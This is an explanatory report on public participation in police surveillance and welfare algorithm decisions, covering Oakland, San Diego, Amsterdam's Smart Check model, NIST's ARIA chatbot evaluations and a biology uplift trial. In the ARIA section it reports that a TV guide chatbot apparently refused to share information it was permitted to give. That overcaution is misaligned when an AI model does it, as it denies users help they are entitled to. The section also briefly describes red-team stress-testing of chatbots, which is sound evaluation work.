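Some US cities have laws requiring public participation in decisions about police surveillance tools, including facial recognition and automatic licence plate readers. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) reports that 25 jurisdictions had passed some version of these laws by 2021. Under Oakland's, one of the strongest, the police cannot acquire a surveillance technology without the city council's approval. Before it votes, the council must consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. The commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists nine seats, one for each of the seven districts, one at-large and one for the mayor, and shows that two were vacant.

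In autumn 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a new contract with Flock Safety for license plate readers (Davis Vanguard, *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety*, 2025). More than 100 people then signed up to speak before a council committee, most of them against the deal, and the committee tied 2–2 (Oakland North, *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract*, 2025). The full council approved the deal 7–1 in December. By then, two commissioners had resigned in frustration at politicians who went ahead despite the commission's concerns (Hoodline, 2025). The police had still not signed the contract the following August (Oakland Review of Books, *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?*, 2026).

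San Diego passed a similar law, the TRUST ordinance, in 2022. It created a Privacy Advisory Board and requires the council to renew its authorisation of each technology every year. In 2023 the board advised the council to reject licence plate readers because the police had not provided information that the ordinance required (OB Rag, *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights*, 2023). The council approved the readers 6–3, and the city installed 500 cameras.

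In November 2025 San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board recommended that the council stop the use of plate readers until the police had made changes. The board listed 31 changes, according to Times of San Diego. Its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) said that neither Flock nor the police were complying with the ordinance. A week later a council committee unanimously set the advice aside, and the council renewed the authorisation in December.

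Eleven months after that, the council voted unanimously to withdraw it. By then it was public that the police had used the cameras to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reports that Raul Campillo, a councilman who had supported the cameras, said the case "calls the entire program into question". The police denied any misuse and said the cameras had helped solve 941 cases and recover 689 stolen vehicles since 2023, though it is unclear from those figures how many cases the police would have solved without them.

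The council had dismissed the board's advice twice and changed its mind over a scandal, so the board deserves little credit for this result. The ordinance did help in another way. It requires an annual vote, so the council's president only had to bring that vote forward from December. A council can cancel a contract without such a law, but somebody has to persuade it to hold a vote first.

Cities without such a vote also hear from the public, and the outcomes are not obviously worse. In Costa Mesa, California, dozens of people spoke against plate readers over four hours and one, a former police chief, spoke in favour. The council voted 6–1 to keep the cameras but seek more control over who sees the data (Los Angeles Times' *Costa Mesa will keep Flock Safety cameras, renegoiate terms of city's contract* (2026)). Oklahoma City's council renewed its contract 5–3 in August 2026. Before the vote,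 the police announced that they would keep the data for seven days instead of 30 and stop sharing it automatically with agencies across the country (KGOU's *Oklahoma City Council renews license plate reader contract despite pushback* (2026)). Opponents still wanted the contract to end.

### What participation changes

In these cities, public pressure changed the rules for using a system more easily than it changed the decision to use it. San Diego's board had some influence over the rules before the scandal. The police department reported in a memo by McAndrew (2025), *Update on Automatic License Plate Reader (ALPR) Use Policy and Audit Improvements*, that it had reviewed its rules on the board's recommendation. The department later told the council that it had expanded its audits and improved its public reports (Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite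 opposition* (2025)).

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) collected 131 AI projects around the world in which participants had a documented way to influence decisions. People helped to define the problem in 85 of them and to evaluate the system in 57, but helped to train the model in only 16 and to develop it in nine. Their absence from training and development matters less for a department that buys a finished model, because it mostly decides the purpose and the rules. Only six of the projects were public consultations, probably because the collection excluded projects in which people had no influence. A survey of more than 80 research papers, cited by Pandey and Saxena, found that most participatory AI projects only consulted people.

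Pandey and Saxena also try to explain why so little changes. They examined 22 documents about Oakland, Detroit and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model has scored families for the risk of child maltreatment since 2016. They argue that officials record participation in categories they can count and file, such as meetings held or concerns about data. Demands that fit no category, above all the demand not to use the system, go unrecorded. They call this the "legibility trap".

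Allegheny County wrote that it had sought the community's views on its project in six meetings. The stakeholders named in its evaluation were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents list families whose data went into the model as participants, though some may have attended without the county recording it. In Detroit, the activist Tawana Petty told the council in 2020 that the city was using facial recognition on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilman said he voted for the technology because crime victims wanted every available tool, which did not answer her point.

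The theory is persuasive about Allegheny County but does not fit San Diego. The board there sent the council a formal memo with its demand to stop, and the council members understood it and voted the other way. Better records would not have helped, because the board could only advise. Pandey and Saxena also treat Oakland's stronger law as a case in which the trap has moved to the question of whether officials will comply. It is hard to say what evidence would count against a theory that can explain its exceptions this way.

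Evidence about trust is thinner. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), a Swiss study of people's willingness to donate data to public AI projects, cites a review of earlier work that often treats participation as a technocratic way to build trust. The cases above suggest that this can backfire. After Costa Mesa's vote, a campaigner said the decision would "fire everyone up to fight even harder", and Petty said she was "beyond exhausted". But both are activists, who were unlikely to trust the police much already. To learn how participation affects everyone else, a city would have to survey residents before and after a process and compare them with residents of a city that had none.

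### Consultation as decoration

The best-known criticism is that officials use participation to make a decision look democratic. Arnstein called participation an "empty ritual" when powerless people take part and nothing changes, because it lets officials claim that they considered all sides. Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, applied the criticism to AI and called the practice "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples. A company that trains a model on users' data without consent or payment treats participation as work, and a one-off focus group is consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which a community helps to decide whether and how to build the system.

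This criticism is right that officials can claim too much legitimacy from consultation. A department that has held a focus group should not say that claimants approved the disability tool. But the criticism goes too far if it implies that consultation is worthless. Denver's residents, Oklahoma City's campaigners and San Diego's board all changed something that affected people, even though they had no power to decide. A department can make it harder to consult only for show by publishing every recommendation it receives, with its answer and reasons. The European Commission could do that for 23 recommendations in a few pages.

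Whether participants should be able to refuse a system outright depends on who should judge it, and elected politicians have a reasonable claim to the final decision. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a US senator, argued in the 1960s that city councils already represent the community. Arnstein answered with an example from the lawyer Adam Walinsky. Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor district of New York with 450,000 people, had only one high school and received no urban renewal money in the programme's early years. A council can represent a city well on average and still neglect one district for decades, and the people a risk score wrongly flags are usually a much smaller minority than the residents of Bedford-Stuyvesant.

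### Who turns up, and who pays

People who come to a hearing are rarely typical. At the Costa Mesa hearing, only one of about 75 speakers favoured the cameras, but residents as a whole were probably less united. People who had got a stolen car back because of the cameras had little reason to stay past midnight. Advisory groups have a similar problem. Arnstein reported that the residents involved in most Model Cities programmes were better off than the unemployed and very poor people they were supposed to represent.

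Choosing people by lottery solves much of this, but it can miss the people most at risk. Suppose 3% of adults claim the disability benefit. A randomly chosen panel of 100 will have about three claimants on average, and a 5% chance of having none. A jury of 20 will have none more than half the time. Organisers can reserve places for claimants or set up a separate group for them. A panel drawn by lottery from the public is well suited to considering whether the state should score claimants at all, but a group of claimants is better at finding out what goes wrong when it does.

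Participation also takes time and money. San Diego's ordinance gave the city one year to review its more than 300 existing technologies, and the council had to extend the deadline to September 2026, StateScoop reported. The council also added exemptions in 2024. Governments can reduce the burden by reserving full reviews for systems that affect people's rights or income, as the Canadian and European rules do for assessments. But exemptions carry a risk. In 2026 the San Diego police signed a contract for another Flock product, Flock Nova, without the board's knowledge (Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026)). Detroit's 2021 surveillance law lets the police skip the council's approval in "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

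Participants bear much of the burden. Some Model Cities residents attended three to five meetings a week, and most did not know they could reclaim the cost of babysitting and transport. One woman complained to Arnstein that when she was surveyed, the interviewer earned $3 an hour "and my washing doesn't get done that day". Oakland's commissioners were volunteers without full-time staff to gather information from the police, and a lawsuit claimed that the city had withheld documents they had requested. Sloane and colleagues want developers to recognise participation as work. Philadelphia did so in the 1960s, when it gave a residents' organisation more than $20,000 a month. The money paid for planners and organisers, and the organisation's leaders received $7 a meeting. Payment can make participants dependent on the body they are supposed to criticise, but without it only people with spare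 time can take part.

Participants often find that officials have already made the decision. Philadelphia's residents first saw the city's application for Model Cities money when it was finished and more than 400 pages long. After threatening to protest, they got two weeks to propose changes. They rewrote the section on their own role, and the city accepted their text word for word. They got five of the 11 seats on the new policy committee. Few claimants could organise such a campaign against a benefits tool, so the department should consult them before it signs a contract, while it can still easily drop the plan. It also needs a contract that it can leave. San Diego's cameras remained in place after the council's vote because they are physically tied to a 2024 streetlight contract, and the city still had to agree with Flock on how to remove them.

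## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm: a case where the safeguards were applied

Amsterdam asked people on benefits for their views about eighteen months before its welfare model, Smart Check, scored a live application. The city also carried out impact assessments, measured the model's bias, tested it on old applications and ran a limited pilot. Few public bodies have done as much. Rotterdam never tested whether its own welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups more often, and France's social security agency never audited its model for bias, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports the model's code and documents as soon as the newsroom asked. Smart Check still failed, and people who followed the project closely disagree about why.

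### The model and its training

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks every welfare application for irregularities and passes suspicious ones to investigators. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced, and payments may arrive late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures in the Pulitzer Center article from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser at the city and former fraud investigator.

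The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, intending it eventually to take over caseworkers' first review of applications. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and be right more often about those they did. They argued, reasonably, that this would also help applicants, because people who receive a benefit by mistake may later have to pay it back. One internal document projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

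The final model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background where people of one origin live close together. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department, but no score led to an automatic refusal.

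Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations, in which staff had labelled each application as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, pointed out that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn those mistakes.

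The past cases were also unusual. More than half carried the label, while the manual process flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The model was therefore trained on many applications that somebody had already found suspicious and few ordinary ones.

### Assessments, approvals and a missing attack

The project's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection impact assessment, the discussion-based IAMA, a separate AI impact assessment and an information security scan. The city also used an audit framework from the national Court of Audit, wrote work instructions and planned training so that staff would not trust the score too much. Three employees were to handle a flagged application before anyone refused it: one to check whether the flag made sense, one to investigate and one to decide.

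The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

The reported safeguards did not include red-teaming. Testers could have invented honest applicants with unsettled lives, such as a woman who had left a violent partner and lived at four addresses in a year, and checked whether the addresses alone pushed her score over 0.56. The journalists later did something similar by creating a hypothetical applicant to see how the model would score one. But such tests would probably not have found the problems that ended the project, because a difference in how often the model wrongly flags men and women shows up only across hundreds of cases.

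### The Participation Council

The Participation Council was a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. Officials presented their plan to it in the autumn of 2021, and two further meetings followed. The council's comments led the city to remove some variables, including age.

In March 2022 the council nevertheless called on the city to stop. According to the city's account on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that treating a person's year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, that the city was using more personal data than the problem justified, and that it was applying algorithms to citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. In its letter, the council argued that the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

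The 3% figure is a good argument against processing everybody's data, since the city would score 100 applicants to find three. It is a weaker argument against checking, because a caseworker already reads every application and the model also looked for honest mistakes. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. He may have been right, but their fear was reasonable, since the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the government a year earlier.

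The city went ahead with the project. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* now presents the project to other officials as an example of participation. It credits the council with "valuable input" but does not mention that the council wanted the project to end.

The city abolished the council in January 2024. It said an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). It did not mention Smart Check in its explanation. Under the city's rules, former members of the old council cannot join its successor (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

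### The first test and four measures of fairness

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, much like the silent run described earlier. The model wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women, people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

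The city also measured bias in its own caseworkers' decisions, which public bodies rarely do before they deploy a model. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

"More often" can mean several things, however. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the city's original model:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
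|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Among people who need no investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Among the people it flags, what share is wrong? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

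On the first three measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. On the fourth, it treated Dutch applicants worse, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. An official who wanted to defend the model could have quoted accurate figures from the last row alone.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do real harm and that this harm should fall equally on every group. They thought the false discovery rate measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

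Dutch law gave Amsterdam little help in choosing variables or fairness measures. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, examined three principles of Dutch administrative law: the duties to give reasons, to prepare decisions carefully and to act without bias. They found all three relevant but too open-ended to settle such choices.

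### Why the measures conflict

The published rates imply that staff had judged about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases to merit investigation. Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, the model would correctly flag 209 Dutch applicants and wrongly flag 137, and would correctly flag 354 non-Dutch applicants and wrongly flag 177.

Suppose the city sets a higher bar for non-Dutch applicants until the model wrongly flags only 137 of them, the same number as for Dutch applicants. Doubtful cases tend to lie close to the bar, so the model loses a smaller proportion of its correct flags than of its wrong ones, and perhaps 310 correct flags remain (an invented figure). The false positive shares are now equal, but 31% of the flags against non-Dutch applicants are wrong, compared with 40% of those against Dutch applicants. The gap in the false discovery rate has therefore grown from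 about six points to nine.

Among applicants who need no investigation, the model is also still more likely to flag those who are not Dutch. It flags 137 of 403 non-Dutch applicants in this position (34%) and 137 of 530 Dutch ones (26%). Wrongful flags fall on the same share of each group as a whole, but the non-Dutch group has fewer applicants who need no investigation.

Lighthouse Reports describes the trade-off as mathematically guaranteed when the true rates differ between groups. In that case, a model that flags anybody wrongly cannot equalise all four measures. If it flags the same share of both groups, and the same share of those flags is wrong, then it wrongly flags the same share of each group. But one group has a larger share of blameless people, so the false positive rate, which is the share of blameless people wrongly flagged, must differ between the groups. A more accurate model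 could still narrow several of the gaps at once, so some of Amsterdam's difficulty came from how often its model was wrong.

The "true rates" here, 47% and 60%, are also uncertain because they come from labels that staff applied. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, their judgments created part of the difference between the groups, and this error affects every measure in the table except the first.

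### The correction

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not reduce the bias, so they reweighted the training data. Nationality was not an input, but the model could still learn to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk. Reweighting weakens this association by making some past cases count more than others.

Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases in the training data merited investigation. To balance the data, the team can count each of those 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25, so that both groups add up to 50. For Western applicants, it would shift the weights the other way. Amsterdam's weights followed this pattern, though its exact figures may have come from a different formula.

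The method worked as the team intended on the test data, where the model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

Other gaps remained or grew. As in the illustration, the gap in the false discovery rate widened substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and this difference grew after the correction. The city did not notice because, as its spokesperson later said, its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

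Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate advising the city, warned officials that a model that was fair to migrants on average might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. A city can check some of these combinations, but each added characteristic leaves fewer people in the group, and the groups soon become too small for the results to mean much.

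The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to begin the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

### The live pilot

During the pilot, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The Algorithm Register dates the pilot to April–July 2023, openresearch.amsterdam to April–August, and Lighthouse Reports to June–August.

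The sources also disagree about what staff did. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, says the model fully replaced manual screening, so the city could not compare the two. According to the register, an employee checked each flagged application before a full investigation began, which may be the review the article describes. But checking only the flagged applications would not show what a caseworker would have done with the rest. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot lacked its most important comparison.

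Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, although the city had built the model to reduce them. The applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged under the manual process.

The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is probably more reliable on the number of investigations, because it used results that the city had calculated from its own case records. But the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, so those results were imperfect too.

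The two accounts may disagree less about bias than they seem to. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 of the applicants were men and 800 were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%, or 98 women against 80 men. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would produce a 22% gap or larger only about one time in thirty. A pilot of this size could therefore reveal a worrying pattern and still leave the city unable to say whether the model discriminated.

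Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports thinks the 0.56 threshold was too low because cases worth investigating were much more common in the model's training data than in real life. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but a threshold that was too low for everybody does not explain why the model became biased against women and Dutch applicants.

### How common the problem is

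A calculation shows how much the training data could mislead. It is an illustration and does not reproduce the pilot's results. It uses the original model's rates for Dutch applicants, which imply that the model flagged about 44% of the people who merited investigation and 26% of those who did not. Apply those two rates to 1,000 applicants in two different situations:

| | 47% merit investigation | 7% merit investigation |
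|---|---|---|
| People who merit investigation | 470 | 70 |
| Of those, flagged | 209 | 31 |
| People who do not | 530 | 930 |
| Of those, flagged | 137 | 240 |
| Total flags | 346 | 271 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 11% |

The model tells the two kinds of applicant apart equally well in both columns, but, as with the police cameras, a smaller share of its flags are right when there are fewer people to find. At the council's figure of 3%, only about one flag in 20 would be right.

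The comparison between groups changes too. In the data behind the published rates, 67% of flags against non-Dutch applicants were right, compared with 60% of flags against Dutch applicants. If 7% of each group merited investigation, the figures would be about 9% for non-Dutch applicants and 11% for Dutch applicants. This was the only measure that had favoured non-Dutch applicants, and it depended on how many of them staff had labelled in the past as meriting investigation.

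The 7% is only a stand-in for the true rate of problems. It is the share of applications that the manual process flagged, and some of those flags were wrong while other problems went unnoticed. The second column is probably too pessimistic as well, because the model's error rates come from cases that had mostly looked odd to somebody, and it would presumably flag fewer ordinary applications. In the pilot, its flags were about as reliable as the caseworkers', which suggests they were right far more than 11% of the time. Still, a 20% gain in accuracy on data like the first column's is weak evidence of how a model will perform in conditions closer to the second's.

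### Stopping

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project, because it had not shown that the algorithm was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Team members wanted to continue testing for perhaps another year, but de Koning accepted that they could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

At the end of the month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The council agreed the following April, according to openresearch.amsterdam, although Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end to autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

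### Did the safeguards work?

One can read this as a success, because the city tested an idea, found that it did not work and dropped it after about 1,600 applications. Michigan's agency, by contrast, made tens of thousands of fraud findings before it reviewed them. Amsterdam had also said beforehand that it would continue only if it could rule out unintended discrimination, and it kept to that condition.

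The two tests deserve most of the credit, however. The first revealed one bias and the pilot revealed another, while the reviewing bodies approved the plans and the written assessments did not lead to a refusal. The Participation Council had predicted, without any data, that the system would discriminate, but the city used its advice to improve the model, not to decide whether to have one. If investigations rose during the pilot and their success rate stayed the same, the city also investigated some blameless people it would otherwise have left alone, though it has not published how many.

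Stopping also depended on a politician willing to do it. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. If the city had measured nothing, it would have had no figures to prompt such criticism.

De Zwart and Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, think the idea was wrong from the start. On this view, the city should have asked whether to score applicants at all, instead of spending four years on how to do it fairly. De Zwart doubts that officials are entitled to use past data to judge people's future behaviour, which nobody can predict. That objection does not fit Smart Check well, because the model looked for problems in existing applications. His stronger argument is that a system that puts a vulnerable group at risk should at least do its job better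 than the staff do. The pilot supports this argument, because Smart Check apparently did not outperform them.

Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with what they saw as claimants' real problems, such as rising living costs and the duty to document every change in their lives. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to meet residents in person. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply. That would use similar data, and a person flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* cites Smart Check and discusses a study of benefit recipients. It reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. Better safeguards might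 therefore not have won over the people the model was scoring.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, is troubled that the city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Berkers called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet agrees that the manual process discriminates, which she says her group had always pointed out, but she does not think this was a reason to add a model.

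Returning to caseworkers was still probably the less harmful choice in 2023. If two methods are right equally often, the one that investigates fewer people does less harm, and nothing in the pilot suggested that the model was fairer. That is a reason to drop the model, but it doesn't justify leaving the caseworkers' process as it is. The city already knows how to measure caseworkers' mistakes, because it did so for the first test. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

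## Do tests before use predict what happens in use?

Smart Check's bias reversed between a test on old applications and a live pilot, and nobody knows how often this happens with other systems. Many buyers act as though it were rare. *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that buyers increasingly choose AI products by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that software can mark, particularly when time or money is short. There is a good case for this, because a benchmark puts no claimant at risk and staff can rerun it whenever the developer updates the model. If a tool only has to copy dates of birth from scanned forms, testing it on a few thousand old forms will show how well it does that, and watching it in an office would add little.

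Others think the serious risks come from what people do with a system. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, argued that existing tests neglect how people act on AI-generated information, which makes real-world failures hard to anticipate. Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, in *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, want field testing and red-teaming done where people will use the system.

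According to NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, they work best when a task is structured, has verifiable answers and stays the same over time. They work less well when the task is subjective, changes or involves a person. Copying dates is therefore well suited to a benchmark, but most of the systems in the earlier sections are less so, because an officer, a claimant or a police operator has to respond to what the software produces.

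### From test questions to claimants' questions

Suppose a supplier reports that a chatbot for disability claimants answered 90 out of 100 benchmark questions correctly. A second NIST guide distinguishes this score from the chatbot's accuracy on similar questions in general, as Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports. If the 100 questions were a random sample from a large pool, the chatbot's accuracy on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

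A longer test would narrow that range, but the department needs to know how accurately the chatbot will answer claimants' questions, which do not come from the stock. Claimants leave out an important fact, or ask about one benefit when they receive another.

Scores can also mislead when a model's training data included the test questions. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data it withholds from developers, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. Secret questions should make the scores more trustworthy, but they may be no closer than public ones to what users ask.

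### The ARIA pilot

NIST has compared kinds of test more directly in Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), the programme to which the public red-teaming exercise of 2024 belonged. NIST withheld the findings from the Arlington round of that exercise, but it did publish a report on the pilot as a whole in November 2025. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications. All were chatbots, and each had to handle at least one of three scenarios:

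- TV Spoilers: discuss a series without revealing anything beyond the episode the user has reached. This stands in for keeping private or dangerous information from people who ask for it.
- Meal Planner: suggest meals that fit a user's allergies, diet and tastes. This stands in for the risk that a system serves some groups worse than others.
- Pathfinder: plan a trip using real places and workable routes. This stands in for the risk that a system confidently states something false.

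Using harmless stand-ins for sensitive information lets NIST reuse its tests and avoid handling real personal data. But NIST has to assume that a chatbot that reveals the ending of a series would also reveal a claimant's address, and the pilot did not test that assumption.

Every application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST asked each one a short set of scripted questions. There were five for Pathfinder and three for the TV application, and the meal planner's eight were all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. In red-teaming, testers tried, for example, to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Refusing to share permitted information also counted as breaking a rule. In field testing, people chatted with the application for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire. Trained annotators later judged 508 of the conversations.

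NIST's field testing was more artificial than the real-world testing described earlier. Testers had to imagine that they wanted to plan a meal and report in a questionnaire how likely they were to cook it, but nobody with an allergy had to eat it.

NIST published example scores for three of the seven applications. They run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk:

| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
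|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST combines the scores. NIST converts each answer from an annotator or a tester to the same 0–10 scale and summarises the answers question by question. For red-teaming and field testing, it then averages the annotators' score with the testers' ratings. Model testing has only the annotators' score, because only an engineer used the model. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores.

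Taking the highest score is cautious because averaging cannot hide a serious problem at one level, but it also means the weakest evidence can determine the total. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from the scripted questions about hamburgers, and Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that small samples produced its high scores, which fed directly into the total.

They suggest three reasons why the meal planner did so much worse on the script than with people. Users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the model may do badly on single scripted questions, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is correct. If users missed the faults, the scripted test was right, and somebody with a nut allergy could be in danger without knowing it. If either of the other explanations is correct, the scripted test was a false alarm.

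### Comparing like with like

Some of the difference between the levels comes from what NIST counted at each one. The scores for red-teaming and field testing include testers' opinions and some extra questions for annotators. Annotators answered five questions at every level, on matters such as broken rules and out-of-date information. Averaging only those five, from the detailed scores in the report, gives a fairer comparison:

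| Five shared questions | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 3.04 | 3.74 | 3.41 |
| Field testing | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

Red-teaming gave somewhat higher scores than field testing for every application, by 0.6 to 0.9 points, as one would expect when people are trying to cause trouble. The scripted test scored the travel planner 1.4 points lower than field testing did, and the meal planner 3.5 points higher. In this comparison, red-teaming more consistently predicted what happened with ordinary testers, but there were only three applications, and the pattern might not hold in a larger study.

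The TV guide's field score also drops from 4.29 to 2.88, so a large part of its apparent risk came from the ratings of testers, who found it unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. The typical tester reported no spoilers, but annotators reading the same kind of session gave rule-breaking a score of 3.26. These results are compatible if the guide sometimes refused to share information it was allowed to give, which would annoy users and break a rule. A department that only surveyed its users would learn that they were annoyed but might not learn why.

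### How far the scores can be trusted

The annotators answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 judgments (15%) about whether an application had broken a rule. In another 223 judgments, they skipped the question because of an earlier answer. When they did decide, they found a broken rule 29% of the time. The figure was 18% in a smaller set of judgments that NIST calls "calibrated". The lower figure could reflect stricter judging or easier conversations, but an agency could not tell from these results whether its chatbot breaks rules in about a fifth or nearly a third of cases.

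NIST (2025) warns that comparing the columns is not meaningful, because each is a different application doing a different task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores have no measure of uncertainty, so they can describe a system but not rank it against others. Only 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers tested the three scored applications. NIST's rules also barred the companies from advertising that they had taken part, which seems wise because a company could easily use a low score in its marketing.

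The pilot's main limitation for this question is that NIST compared the three levels of testing only with one another, and did not follow any of the applications into ordinary use to see which level had best predicted what happened.

NIST's later publications are about how to design such tests. Its *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, from September 2026, outlines the components of an evaluation in the style of the pilot. An August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organisation decides what it wants to find out, then chooses "events" and "tools" that produce data about it. For the disability chatbot, the events might be a scripted test and a trial with former claimants, both producing data on wrong deadlines. This method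 should help a department that doesn't know where to start, but the department would still need evidence of how well the results predict what happens after launch. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

### Written tests and laboratory work

A randomised trial in biology compared scores on written tests with what people managed to do. Governments worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a dangerous organism, and written tests had made this look urgent because the leading models outperformed experts on questions about laboratory procedures, troubleshooting and biological knowledge.

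In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the ordinary internet, and asked them all to carry out a series of laboratory tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the other group. The researchers had registered their plan beforehand, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

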